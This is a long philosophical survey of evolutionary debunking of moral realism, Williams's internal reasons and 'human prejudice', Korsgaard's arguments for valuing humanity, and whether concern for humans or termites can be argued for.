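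Street thinks the simpler account also explains more. True beliefs about fires helped our ancestors because fires could burn them, but nobody has explained how knowledge of independent moral truths would have helped. The tracking account also cannot easily explain why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders if, as many now think, doing so is a mistake.

Street concludes that realism is false. She holds that nothing was valuable before there was life, and that things became valuable because living creatures began to value them. People can still be wrong about value. On the kind of view she describes, a man who despises outsiders is wrong if his contempt would not survive scrutiny in light of everything else he values. But there is no standard beyond what valuing creatures care about. If "good" in each species' language refers to whatever its members' attitudes pick out, a human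 who calls caste bad and a termite who calls it good do not contradict each other. Realists find this hard to accept, since the human seems to be rejecting exactly what the termite praises.

Pain is the realist's best example, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street replies that its badness depends on the sufferer's dislike of it. If a drug made a patient enjoy the sensation in his broken leg, the sensation itself would no longer give him a reason to stop it. Some realists agree that pain is bad because the one who feels it dislikes it, and deny only that its badness depends on anyone judging it bad. Both sides can therefore accept that a termite's pain would be bad for the termite, even if the termite never judged it bad.

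Other realists question whether Darwin makes any difference here. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can answer Street regardless of whether a certain normative claim is true. If so, her dilemma adds nothing to the old puzzle of how anyone could know moral truths, though that puzzle remains.

### The case for an exception

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, look for a moral belief that Street's argument does not undermine. They are willing to give up many common-sense beliefs, including the belief that people owe more to their own children, unless someone can defend them on grounds other than strong feeling. But they think universal benevolence survives the argument, because natural selection would not have favoured people who cared as much about strangers as about themselves and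 their families, and so cannot explain why anyone believes that everyone's good matters equally.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think reason explains the appeal of universal benevolence. Reasoning helps animals survive, but it may also lead them to truths that are of no use to them, as it does in mathematics. If universal benevolence is such a truth, rational beings should tend to converge on it, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer point to similar ideas among Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers. They also claim to have solved Sidgwick's problem of the conflict between self-interest and impartiality, because evolution can explain the appeal of the first but not the second. On this view, Darwin's example of the bees casts doubt on customs about brothers and daughters, but not on the abstract principle of benevolence.

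Street had anticipated this appeal to by-products. She argued that an ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and would be no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by accident. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that no specialised ability is needed if ordinary reasoning can grasp these truths. However, people who believe in universal benevolence have to say that it is self-evident, because they cannot prove it to one another as mathematicians can prove their more surprising results.

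Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, doubts that evolution can decide between benevolence and self-interest. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from the paper it discusses, Crisp (2025) points out that selection favours people who care about themselves and their relatives, so it would produce neither pure egoists nor pure altruists. Even if self-concern was useful to our ancestors, he adds, this would not refute egoism, just as the usefulness of arithmetic does not cast doubt on 7 + 5 = 12. He also notes that the religious traditions mostly teach kindness within particular roles or as part of an exchange, which is very different from Sidgwick's principle. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, goes further and argues that belief in rational benevolence is itself open to debunking.

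Crisp nevertheless leans towards impartiality, for reasons that have little to do with evolution. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants are willing to waste something good for no reason, and another whose inhabitants will give up their own good for others and don't think it matters whose good it is. He finds it harder to think of the first group as rational.

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Guy Kahane (2014) grants that universal benevolence may escape the evolutionary objection, but argues that a rule to treat everyone's good alike gives no guidance until people know what is good for anyone. The obvious answer is that suffering is bad and pleasure good. But few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution than the belief that pain is bad, since animals that enjoyed injury would have been less likely to survive. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit favouring one's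 own children, it should discredit this belief as well. Any defence of the belief about pain might also rescue partiality.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer noticed the problem and replied that if evolution could explain every theory of well-being, this would only rule out preferring one theory because it alone could not be explained that way, and that one of them might still be true. Kahane finds the reply inadequate. Members of a cult may argue about what makes their leader great, but if they discover that they think him great only because someone brainwashed them, they should not simply resume the argument.

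A better reply is that people learn that pain is bad by being in pain, and do not have to infer it from an inherited belief. Natural selection may explain why a burn hurts, but that does not show that the burned person is wrong to think the pain is bad. People do not seem to learn from any similar experience that their own children matter more than other people's. If this difference is real, universal benevolence has some basis after all, at least where suffering is concerned.

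### Whether the termite would agree

The argument for benevolence depends on what natural selection would favour, and selection has worked differently on termites. In many species a worker never reproduces. Its genes spread through the relatives it feeds and defends, so selection can favour workers that sacrifice themselves for the nest. A termite philosopher should therefore be suspicious of self-sacrifice, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer are of selfishness. She might find that termite evolution could not explain the idea that each termite should pursue only its own good. She might then conclude that egoism is a discovery of pure reason, by the same reasoning that is supposed to vindicate benevolence among humans.

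De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that a principle needs more than the lack of an evolutionary explanation. It must also seem self-evident after careful reflection, and other careful thinkers must agree with it. They could add that universal benevolence would pass the evolutionary test in both species. Wilson's termites make war on other colonies, and selection would hardly have led them to care as much about a rival nest, or a human family, as about their own. Evolution can more easily explain why humans favour their families and termites their nest than why either should care about everyone equally.

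But passing this test does not show that a principle is true. The termite would also have to find it self-evident, and she already finds caste and cannibalism self-evident. The religious thinkers who are supposed to have converged on benevolence were all human, so their agreement may be due to human nature. The termite might find Street's theory easier to accept. Street imagines an alien with entirely different values who reaches her conclusion by the same arguments, provided it shares human standards for what to believe. In that case, the two species would agree about where values come from but might share no values.

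Even if the termite accepted universal benevolence, she would still have to work out what is good for others. (Accepting it might not move her to help humans if she did not care about them, but that is a separate question.) If she thought darkness was good for everyone, she might wall up the windows of a human house out of kindness. She could avoid this by asking what each being finds good or bad for itself, and both species could then accept dark nests for termites and bright houses for humans. They might still disagree about what counts as an individual. Sidgwick's principle gives equal importance to the good of each individual, and a termite might insist that the individual is the colony. She and the aunt in Los Angeles could then both accept the principle but disagree about whether the gas had killed a thousand individuals or one.

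## Whether concern for humans can be argued for from outside it (1972 to 2023)

The termite philosopher might accept that everyone's good matters equally and still have no wish to help a human family. Many philosophers think no further argument could give her that wish. They hold that an argument can bring an agent to care about humans only by starting from something the agent already cares about. A termite who cared about any creature that suffers might start to care about humans once she learned that they suffer. A termite who cared only about her nest would not, though she might spare humans who were useful to it.

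This claim is only about arguments, so it allows that a drug, a friendship or a different upbringing could change what someone cares about. It is also about what would motivate an agent, though people often confuse it with a claim about justification. Even if no argument will move the termite to help, she may still have a reason to, just as a smoker can have an excellent reason to stop even if no argument ever gets him to do it.

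Whether the claim matters depends on what counts as "something else that leads there". If every possible aim led to concern for humans, the claim would be true but unimportant, because anyone could be argued into that concern from aims they already had. It matters only if some agents could think clearly, know all the facts and still care about nothing that would lead them to care about humans.

### Hume and the amoralist

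The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A woman can work out that a bridge is about to collapse, but she will stay off it only if she wants to avoid being hurt. Hume thought reasoning can show that a desire is unreasonable only if the desire rests on a mistake about what exists or about how to get something. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

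Hume did not recommend this preference, and he thought nearly everyone has some sympathy with other people. He would expect arguments on behalf of humans to persuade most people, because most people already have the concern these arguments need. Kant, by contrast, thought that knowing an act is right is enough to give a person a reason to do it, whatever she wants, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bernard Williams explains.

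Williams, a British philosopher, sided with Hume on this. In *The amoralist*, a chapter of his 1972 book *Morality*, he began with the question "Why should I do anything?", which can express despair about everything or, as with the amoralist, defiance of morality in particular. Pomona College's *Amoralism and Subjectivism* (2022), a set of lecture notes on the book, lists what the amoralist must avoid to stay outside morality. He can't resent how others treat him, think of himself as an especially good person, or help people simply because they need it.

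Even a gangster may find the last of these hard to avoid. Suppose he looks after his mother because she is ill and needs him. He already knows what it is to act for someone else's sake, and a friend might get him to notice that his neighbour is ill too. Williams thought this would take an extension of the man's sympathy and imagination rather than an argument. Responding to one person's need and ignoring everyone else's is in a way inconsistent, but the gangster contradicts himself only if his reason for helping was just that somebody needed it, rather than that *his mother* did.

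A psychopath who cares about nobody lacks even this starting point. Williams did not think it mattered whether we could show that such a person is irrational or mistaken.

### Gin, petrol and the army

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams turned from what will move people to what they have reason to do. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes a bottle of petrol contains gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why. But it would be odd to say he had a reason to drink petrol, because he would be acting on a mistake. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If the man would put the bottle down on learning what was in it, he has a reason to put it down now.

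Williams concluded that a person has a reason to do something only if he could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from what he already cares about. Reasons of this kind are *internal reasons*. He deliberates from his loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as his desires, and none of these need be selfish. Deliberating includes finding the means to an end, working out how to fit several aims together, and deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more. People also use their imagination, and may stop wanting something once they picture what it would be like. The father in Los Angeles might picture the termites taking several days to die, and find that he cared enough to pay for a faster method.

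An *external reason* would be one that a person has regardless of what he cares about. Williams took his example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family would still insist that he has a reason to enlist even if they knew that nothing he cared about could lead him to do so.

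Williams doubted that there are any external reasons. He argued that it must be possible for someone to act on a reason, so a reason must be able to explain an action. Owen's supposed reason cannot by itself explain his enlisting, since he had it all along and felt no wish to enlist. He would have to come to believe in it. A rousing speech from his family might make him believe in it, but people who defend external reasons think he could come to believe in it by reasoning correctly. Williams replied that if Owen's reasoning started from something he already cared about, the reason was internal after all. If it did not, Williams saw no way for it to produce a new motive.

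Williams was willing to call an unmoved person cruel or selfish, or to say that things would be better if he changed. He objected only to the suggestion that the person must be irrational, which he called "bluff". So even if an agent has no reason to care about humans, humans can still condemn it by their own standards.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out a gap in this argument in 1986. Williams had given grounds for thinking that a reason must be able to move anyone who reasons well, but he had not shown that all good reasoning about what to do must start from a person's particular desires. If some conclusions follow simply from being able to act for reasons, everyone with that ability could reach them, and they would give everyone internal reasons.

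It is also hard to tell what conclusions a real person could reach by deliberating. Williams accepted that there is no sharp boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. When a man says he doesn't care about his health, his friends may still tell him he has a reason to take his medicine, because they suspect that at some level he wants to be well. People who plead with a cruel man may similarly hope that at some level he cares about the people he hurts.

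### Minds that no argument would move

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, suggests more broadly that for any argument, however convincing it seems to humans, at least one possible mind would reject it. He considers all the minds that can be described in a trillion bits or less. A statement about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false.

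The number alone does not prove this, because some statements are true of all these minds, such as that a trillion bits are enough to specify each one. Yudkowsky's other argument is better. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is a physical event inside it. If a transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind agrees, an engineer could build a nearly identical mind with an added mechanism that changes the output to −3 volts. Yudkowsky thinks people find this hard to accept because they imagine that every mind contains a reasonable ghost that can inspect the machinery and overrule it. There is no such ghost, so whether an argument convinces a mind depends on how that mind works.

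Arguments outside morality also fail to convince some possible minds. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a standard rule puts the chance that the next ball will be red at 5/7. A mind with different assumptions about the barrel could follow the same laws of probability and get 2/7. For any proof in arithmetic, some possible mind would reject it, but few people conclude that arithmetic is a matter of taste. Yudkowsky himself says that validity and objectivity cannot depend on convincing every possible mind. His argument supports the claim that some minds would never care about humans, but it doesn't settle whether those minds would be wrong.

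Kant could accept all of this, because he was talking about rational beings, and a machine that reverses its conclusions at the last moment is not reasoning well. A better counterexample would be an agent that reasons as well as anyone and still does not care.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, imagined such agents in a 2023 parable. Travellers from Earth meet the drones of an Ant Queen. The drones explain that they would like to kill the humans, take their resources and lay eggs in their corpses, but that the humans are unfortunately too powerful, so perhaps the two sides could trade. When the humans learn that the queen is sentient, they ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. The drones answer that it doesn't, and that this respect is a human trait.

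Like Wilson's speech by a civilised termite, the parable is fiction, and a Kantian could say that the queen has not thought hard enough. Soares was using it to correct a more common mistake. He hopes for a future in which all kinds of creatures flourish, however strange their pleasures might seem to humans, and the mistake is to assume that everyone would share this hope because it includes them. The humans in the story want the queen to be happy, but that does not make her want the same for them.

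The drones do have an internal reason to leave the humans alone, because they would lose a fight. Bentham thought fear had played a similar role in human law. The drones' reason would disappear if the humans became weak, and it does not make the queen care about the humans for their own sake.

### Korsgaard's argument from valuing oneself

Korsgaard makes the most ambitious attempt to argue for concern for others without assuming any to begin with. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that anyone who values anything at all must value humanity, both in herself and in other people. If she is right, the gangster could reason from anything he cares about to concern for everyone, even if he did not love his mother.

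Korsgaard's argument starts from the fact that people, unlike other animals, can step back from their desires. Hungry people can notice that they want to eat and ask whether this is a reason to do so. They need some way to answer before they can decide, and Korsgaard thinks they find it in their *practical identities*, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a friend, a Catholic or a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist keeps a patient's secrets because, if she revealed them, she would no longer be the psychiatrist she values being.

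A person can give up most of these identities, but she must have some, or she would have no reasons to act. She needs them because she is a reflective animal, which is roughly what Korsgaard means by being human. If she asks why being a psychiatrist matters, part of the answer is that humans need roles like this to live by. That answer gives her a reason only if she thinks it matters whether humans get what they need. Korsgaard therefore concludes that whenever a person acts for a reason, she treats her own humanity as valuable.

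The argument does not apply to an agent that never steps back from its desires, and termites presumably never do. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, adds that a machine might be extremely good at getting what it wants without having conscious goals or values. An agent that does step back might also refuse to go further. Williams's drinker could step back, notice that he wants gin and decide to have some, without thinking that his drinking it is good or that he is important.

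Korsgaard's *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021) reports that readers have also asked why something must be valuable just because all value depends on it. Nobody could enjoy a painting without oxygen, yet people do not value oxygen for its own sake. Korsgaard now replies that she does not need such a general principle. In her view, to value a person is to treat that person's interests or choices as worth promoting or respecting. Someone who pursues her interests simply because they are hers treats herself this way, and so already values herself. This reply is better, but it does not cover everyone who values something. A woman who spends her life protecting a forest may think that the forest matters and that she does not. Korsgaard would say that the forest has value only because someone values it, but the woman could deny this if she were a realist about value.

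The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a different problem in a commentary on Korsgaard's lectures. A mafioso has a practical identity too, and he may live up to it by killing people when his boss tells him to. Korsgaard accepted that this gives him a real obligation, but she thought that if he kept reflecting, he would see that his role depends on the value of humanity, which requires him to give the role up. Her reply works only if valuing his own humanity requires him to value his victims' humanity too.

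Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone does not give someone a reason to care about other people. To be consistent, the mafioso only has to admit that his victim's humanity matters to the victim, just as his own matters to him. Similarly, two chess players can each accept that the other has a reason to win without having to help the other do so.

In the 1990s Korsgaard tried to close this gap by arguing that reasons are public. She adapted Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could possibly understand, because nothing would count as that person using a word wrongly. Korsgaard thinks that people can share reasons, as they can share meanings. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The man cannot hear the question as mere noise. He realises that he would resent the treatment and think that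 the other person ought to stop. If he would demand this just because he is a person, he has to admit that the stranger, who is also a person, can demand it too.

Philosophers have repeatedly criticised this appeal to public reasons, as *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* notes. Understanding someone's reason is different from having it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but she has no reason to let him. The tormentor might likewise understand the stranger's plea and carry on. The paper defends a qualified version of Korsgaard's conclusion by appealing to Adam Smith's moral philosophy, which is based on people's sympathy with one another. Smith thought people sympathise by imagining themselves in someone else's place, so this repair may be enough for humans but may not work on an agent that feels nothing when it imagines this.

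In her more recent answer, Korsgaard compares humanity to citizenship. If a woman says she may vote because she is a citizen, she must accept that other citizens may vote too. In the same way, if she thinks her power of rational choice entitles her to decide what is worth pursuing, she must accept that everyone with that power is entitled to do so. But a French citizen can agree that Germans may vote, though only in Germany. Similarly, the Ant Queen could say that humans decide what is worth pursuing for humans, while she decides for herself.

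Korsgaard would reply that people who choose an end expect others not to interfere, and even to help them in an emergency. They therefore make claims on others, and cannot reasonably refuse similar claims in return. This is a good reply to most humans, but the queen could avoid it by making no such claims. She can prefer that humans stay out of her way without thinking they owe it to her. Korsgaard's argument therefore seems to work only on agents who already see themselves as one person among others.

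### Korsgaard on animals

Kant thought that animals fall outside morality because they cannot reason, but Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* that a "natural extension" of her own argument covers them. A person is an animal as well as a reflective being, and could not value anything without valuing her animal nature. A living thing acts to preserve itself, and pain is how an animal perceives that it has a reason to change its condition. Korsgaard thought that an animal's cries, like a person's words, are more than mere noise. This version of the argument gives little support for counting termites, because their alarm signals do not sound to humans like cries of pain.

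Korsgaard developed the argument in later work, including the 2004 lecture *Fellow Creatures*. She now says that people do two things when they choose an end. They claim the authority to decide what is worth pursuing, which only a rational being can do. They also treat what is good for them as simply good, and much of that, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, is good for them because they are animals. She concludes that people must value all sentient beings as ends in themselves, whether or not these beings can reason. This would include termites if they are sentient.

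An agent who values its own good but sees no reason to value that of other humans could refuse to value the good of animals on the same grounds. But someone who already accepts that other people's pain matters presumably does not think it matters only because those people can reason. If he does not, Korsgaard can ask why he ignores the pain of animals that can't reason.

### Whether an unmoved agent can be wrong

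A moral realist does not need an argument that would persuade everyone. Korsgaard discusses an example from T. M. Scanlon, another Harvard philosopher, in which a driver will injure and perhaps kill a pedestrian unless he turns the wheel. Scanlon thinks this fact is a reason to turn the wheel even if the driver does not see it as one. When Korsgaard asked him about such cases, he said he did not think argument could always get people to recognise their reasons. Such a realist can agree that nothing would persuade the Ant Queen to care about humans, and still say she has a reason not to lay eggs in them.

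Williams would ask what this adds to calling the queen cruel. The realist can answer that she is mistaken, much as a person who ignores clear evidence is mistaken even if nobody can persuade him. The comparison is fair, but it does not show that there are moral truths for her to miss, and realists still have to answer Street's question about how anyone could know such truths.

People who look for a reason that would bind every rational agent usually hope it will protect humans, but a reason that is independent of human concern might not. *What might superintelligences value?* suggests that if knowledge leads rational beings to share the same values, very intelligent beings might find a higher purpose to which humans are irrelevant.

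### The same claim about termites

The whole claim about humans applies equally to termites. The daughter may have no argument that would make her father care about termites, but he could not give an indifferent Martian one for caring about his family. If lacking such an argument discredited her concern for termites, it would also discredit his concern for humans. It discredits neither, so the claim gives him no grounds for putting humans first.

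Korsgaard does not argue that humans rank above other animals either. She thinks people should value their moral nature by living up to moral standards. She points out that a man can take being a father very seriously without thinking badly of men who have no children.

Whether consistency requires the father to care about animals as well as humans depends on why he cares about humans. If he wants to stop a child's pain because of how it feels, he has the same reason to stop a similar pain in a pig, and in a termite if termites can have one. But if he cares about the child's pain only because the child is human, he can ignore the pig's without contradicting himself, just as a mother can consistently love her own children and not other people's.

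People often don't know which of these describes them. The father could imagine finding an injured Martian in his garden. If he would want to relieve its pain, his concern doesn't depend on the sufferer being human, and he needs some other reason to ignore the pig. If he wouldn't want to, his concern may be for humans as such. He might also find that he cares about pain in any creature but more about pain in humans, in which case the termites would count for something.

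Refusing to extend concern can be a mistake even on Williams's view. If the father ignores a dog's broken leg because he thinks dogs feel nothing, he is acting on a false belief, like the man with the petrol. Or he may know that the dog is in pain but never have thought about what this is like for it. If thinking about it would make him care, he already has an internal reason to help.

Imagination is a less reliable guide to termites, because people can feel sorry for a battered teddy bear and feel nothing for an animal that is suffering. The father can picture the termites in agony to find out whether he would care, but he needs evidence to know whether they are suffering. If he had evidence that they were suffering, imagined their situation as well as anyone can, and still did not care, Williams would say he had no internal reason to spare them. A realist could still say he was wrong, and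 his daughter could call him heartless even if she rejected realism.

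## Bernard Williams's defence of siding with humans, and the replies (2002 to 2018)

If the father has thought carefully about the termites and still cares more about his family, he may wonder whether he needs a further reason to put humans first. Williams thought he did not. In 2002, the year before he died, Williams gave a lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, defending people who give other humans special consideration simply because they are human. It appeared in print a few years later. Grau notes in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) that Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist who rejects the lecture's conclusion, calls it the most sophisticated defence of a widely held view.

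### Mattering to the universe and mattering to us

Williams began with the idea that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers who praised the dignity of man thought this importance was great. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched and fallen, but that their fall was a central concern of God's. Williams found the same idea in people who conclude from the size of the universe that human life is insignificant, because they still assume that the universe has a scale of importance and put humans near the bottom of it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote gloomily in this way. His younger colleague Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.

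Williams thought there was no such scale. The universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it, just as somebody who never sat an exam has neither passed nor failed. But humans matter a great deal from their own point of view. Williams found this unsurprising, since the people asking whether humans matter, and the people they are asking, are all human.

He used this to answer the charge that people who put humans first have an inflated idea of themselves. They need only mean that humans are more important *to us*, without making the mistake of claiming that humans are absolutely more important than other animals. In one of his examples, people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building and do everything they can to rescue them, without asking anything else about who is inside. "It's a human being" is a reason by itself, without a theory about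 what makes humans special.

Williams thought that such a theory wouldn't help anyway. Humans have languages, literatures and technologies far beyond those of other animals, but he could not see what this had to do with eating other animals and not humans. It would be relevant only if it were simply better for culture and technology to flourish than for the abilities of other species to do so, and he thought that this claim brought back the cosmic scale. Similarly, he argued that people who use insecticides need not claim that it is simply better for humans to flourish at the expense of insects. He considered the variety of insects one of the most spectacular products of evolution, and said that even if one sort of animal did deserve to flourish more than the others, it was not clear why it should be us. By this reasoning, the father in Los Angeles could have the termites gassed without believing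 that a family is superior to a termite colony.

Williams did not mean to excuse cruelty. He noted that the word "humane" describes sympathy with animals as well as with people, and he thought people have reasons to extend their sympathies to other animals. He conceded that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular ways of treating animals, but he objected to their belief that human sympathies need approval from somewhere outside human life.

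But the critics may not need that approval either. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, points out that a person can deny that humans matter more without taking a cosmic point of view. The daughter's concern for the termites is as much a human judgement as her father's lack of it. The aunt asked why the family should judge by human values at all. If Williams is right that there is no cosmic scale, he can answer that they have nothing else to judge by. But that does not show that they should put humans first. For that, he relied on the fact that most people do favour humans and on his view that this is not a prejudice.

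### The comparison with racism

Singer compares people who discount a pig's pain to racists, who discount the interests of other races. Williams replied that few racists or sexists have thought "he's black" or "she's a woman" was a sufficient reason for anything. They discriminated without giving reasons until someone challenged them, and then claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or had weaker characters. These claims were at least relevant to who should have a job or a vote, but they were false, and they served to keep the system going. People who favour humans, by contrast, say openly that they believe in human rights, and they can give "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason for helping a creature.

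In a 2010 essay that Grau quotes at length, Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental. A racist could also say "because he's white" and stop there, and someone who favours humans could offer a bad theory, such as that humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they must work. This is a fair reading, but it does little to support Williams's conclusion. A racist who gave up his false claims about intelligence and simply preferred his own race would be more honest, but hardly anyone would think he had stopped being prejudiced. Williams himself admitted that the difference does not necessarily clear the preference for humans, since a critic can say that a prejudice must be very deep if people can't even give reasons for it.

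Grau thinks the difference matters for another reason. Many people's concern for human beings is at least as basic as anything they could cite to support it, so they may be unable to justify it even if they are hiding nothing. Williams argued that his opponents are in the same position. Singer thinks that killing a being is more serious if it is self-aware and sees itself as existing over time. Williams asked why these properties should matter morally if being human does not. If the answer is that we value them, we also value being human. If the answer is that the world is better for containing them, he thought his opponents were imagining that the universe approved of their values.

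This argument works better against appeals to self-awareness than against appeals to suffering. The Charleston notes treat the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics which, like Williams's own, doesn't need the universe's approval. If people learn that pain is bad just by being in pain, this starting point also has some support that the preference for humans lacks.

Williams also contrasted animals with oppressed people. Women and black people could demand justifications from those who oppressed them, and in the end they spoke for themselves. Other animals will never do this, so humans will always have to act as their trustees, and the only question is how humans should treat them. A white man who thought that the only question about black people was how "we" should treat "them" would already be prejudiced. The contrast is real, but it does not show that people treat animals fairly.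 A trustee who always decided in his own favour would be a bad trustee, and most people think that babies' inability to ask for justifications obliges adults to take more care of their interests.

### An observer who takes in all suffering

Many utilitarians explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and, in the simplest version, wants as little suffering as possible. They say ordinary people care too little about suffering that is far away or happens to another species, and would act better if they saw it as the observer does.

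Williams asked what it would be like to be this observer. Every creature's pain would have to be as vivid to him as his own. Anyone who took in all the suffering in the world at a given moment, even for a few seconds, would go through "an unendurable nightmare". Williams thought that an observer who acted on this knowledge would destroy the planet if he could, along with any others that contained as much suffering. Williams concluded that people who don't care equally about all suffering are not falling short of a standard, and that they could not stay sane otherwise.

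Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take in happiness too. Singer wants people to do what has the best consequences on balance, so pleasures count as well as pains, and he says only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to want to end the world. Grau answers that anyone who felt all that pain would find little consolation in the pleasures. He compares this to a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world of happy people if he first had to torture one small child to death. Alyosha says no. Grau grants that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one. The comparison also assumes that no amount of happiness for others could make up for what happens to the child. Alyosha seems to believe this, but Singer denies it.

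Utilitarians can also say that they never asked anyone to feel everybody's pain. Equal consideration is a rule about how much weight to give interests, and a judge can weigh two strangers' interests equally without sharing the distress of either. Savulescu offers Singer as an example of someone who tries to care about all suffering and is still able to live. Grau thinks this misses the point, because Singer at most recognises a duty to care equally and doesn't come close to caring as the observer would. But recognising the duty, and acting on it where possible, may be all that Singer's principle requires. The nightmare is a good reason for people not to model their feelings on the observer's, but it doesn't settle how much a termite's pain should count when the father is choosing between gas and heat.

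Williams also worried that people who took guidance from the observer would apparently have to stop predators from killing their prey, since animals cause a lot of one another's suffering. Utilitarians usually answer that this would be a poor use of time and energy. Williams thought this was a weak rationalisation, and that people really reject the idea because they see it is crazy. Jeff McMahan, his former doctoral student, was prepared to accept it. He wrote in 2010 that he was inclined to think people have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species. Grau sees a clash between two sensibilities, one much readier than the other to revise ordinary morality when a theory conflicts with it, and he doubts that argument will ever fully settle the matter.

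### The benevolent aliens

No animal on earth can answer humans back, but intelligent aliens might. Williams said that if such aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. He thought some cases would be easy. If the aliens proposed to eat us, we should defend ourselves, and it would be crazy to debate whether they had a right to eat us. It would also be easy if they wanted to help us in ways we could recognise as help.

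He then described some harder cases. The aliens might be kind and want to live closely with us, but have faces that seem to seethe with worms. They might also want, peacefully, to make the world more disgusting by our standards. Or they might be fairly good-looking, reasonable and benevolent, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that such societies become unstable if a species asserts itself too much or its cultures are too independent, so they propose to rid humans, painlessly, of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

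Williams imagined that humans would split into collaborators and resisters. Out of loyalty to their species, the resisters would campaign under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", much as Basque separatists defend the Basques. Williams considered this the main lesson of the story, because he thought that people already act on this loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely need to state it, since no other creature on earth could appeal to its own species in return.

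The collaborators might appeal to principles that any rational being could share. Williams observed that such principles might require only that the two species keep their distance. But if humans and aliens had to live together, the principles might not protect human peculiarities, and the collaborators would then have to give these up. Williams then imagined that the aliens know human history well, are fair-minded and far-sighted, and conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator reluctant to agree could not be sure that her reluctance was not just another selfish prejudice. Williams thought the only question left by then would be "Which side are you on?"

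Singer answered in 2009 that he was "on the side that does what is right". In the passage, which Grau quotes, he called it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But he thought that if there really were none, and removing humanity would prevent much greater injustice and misery, people should overcome their tribal instincts and accept it.

Singer lists race and religion among the tribes that people side with, right or wrong. A segregationist could have asked a white neighbour who supported civil rights which side he was on, so the question is no way to tell good loyalties from bad ones. Williams knew that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence. He also noticed that many people approve of it in subordinate groups and disapprove of it in dominant ones. He called this a good question but didn't pursue it. It affects how much his story can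 show, because the aliens are far more powerful than the humans, and people who sympathise with the resisters may do so because the resisters are weaker. Humans are the stronger side when they fumigate a house to kill termites.

People also don't need species loyalty to oppose the aliens. They might think it wrong to alter the minds of any intelligent creatures without their consent, or to kill them because others would be better off. Regan's theory of rights forbids such killing. Someone who held this view would also object if humans did the same to the aliens, so she would be resisting on principle, not favouring her own species. Williams's story is a much bigger problem for people who judge everything by its total results.

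Savulescu is closer to that position, but he defends resistance on different grounds. He says self-interest can give people reasons that compete with morality, so a soldier who is morally required to die for his country might still have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether a universal morality could justify resistance. Savulescu also accepts that, on his view, smarter people have more of a right to live, and that humans might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* asks whether loyalty to humanity could give people a reason to preserve human nature, and concludes that such loyalty could at most limit how far they should enhance themselves.

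### How much loyalty can justify

McMahan recalls in *Bernard Williams* that Williams, his supervisor, made fun of vegetarians. McMahan was a vegetarian but was too intimidated to ask why. For years, when he told people that there were no good arguments for eating meat, he added that Williams must have some. Shortly after Williams died, a friend sent McMahan the text of the lecture. He found it "a profound disappointment", or perhaps a relief, because he thought it contained nothing new and could not justify what people do to animals.

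McMahan agrees that special relationships give people reasons. A father has much more reason to save his own child than to save a stranger, but his reason not to *kill* a stranger is not much weaker than his reason not to kill his child. McMahan argues that if belonging to the same species is a special relationship, people may have more reason to help a human than an animal with similar mental capacities, but their reason not to torment or kill the animal is no weaker. On this view, the father could rescue his daughter from a fire before any number of termites, but that would not permit him to poison them. To justify poisoning them, he would have to show that termites have no claim against being killed, or only a weak one.

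McMahan also argues that weaker relationships justify less partiality. People have a strong reason to put their own children first, but hardly any reason, as individuals, to help a stranger from their own country before one from another. He puts shared species at the weak end of this range, next to shared race. He says little to support this, and Williams's example of the burning building seems to count against it, since people will go to great lengths for strangers when all they know about them is that they are human.

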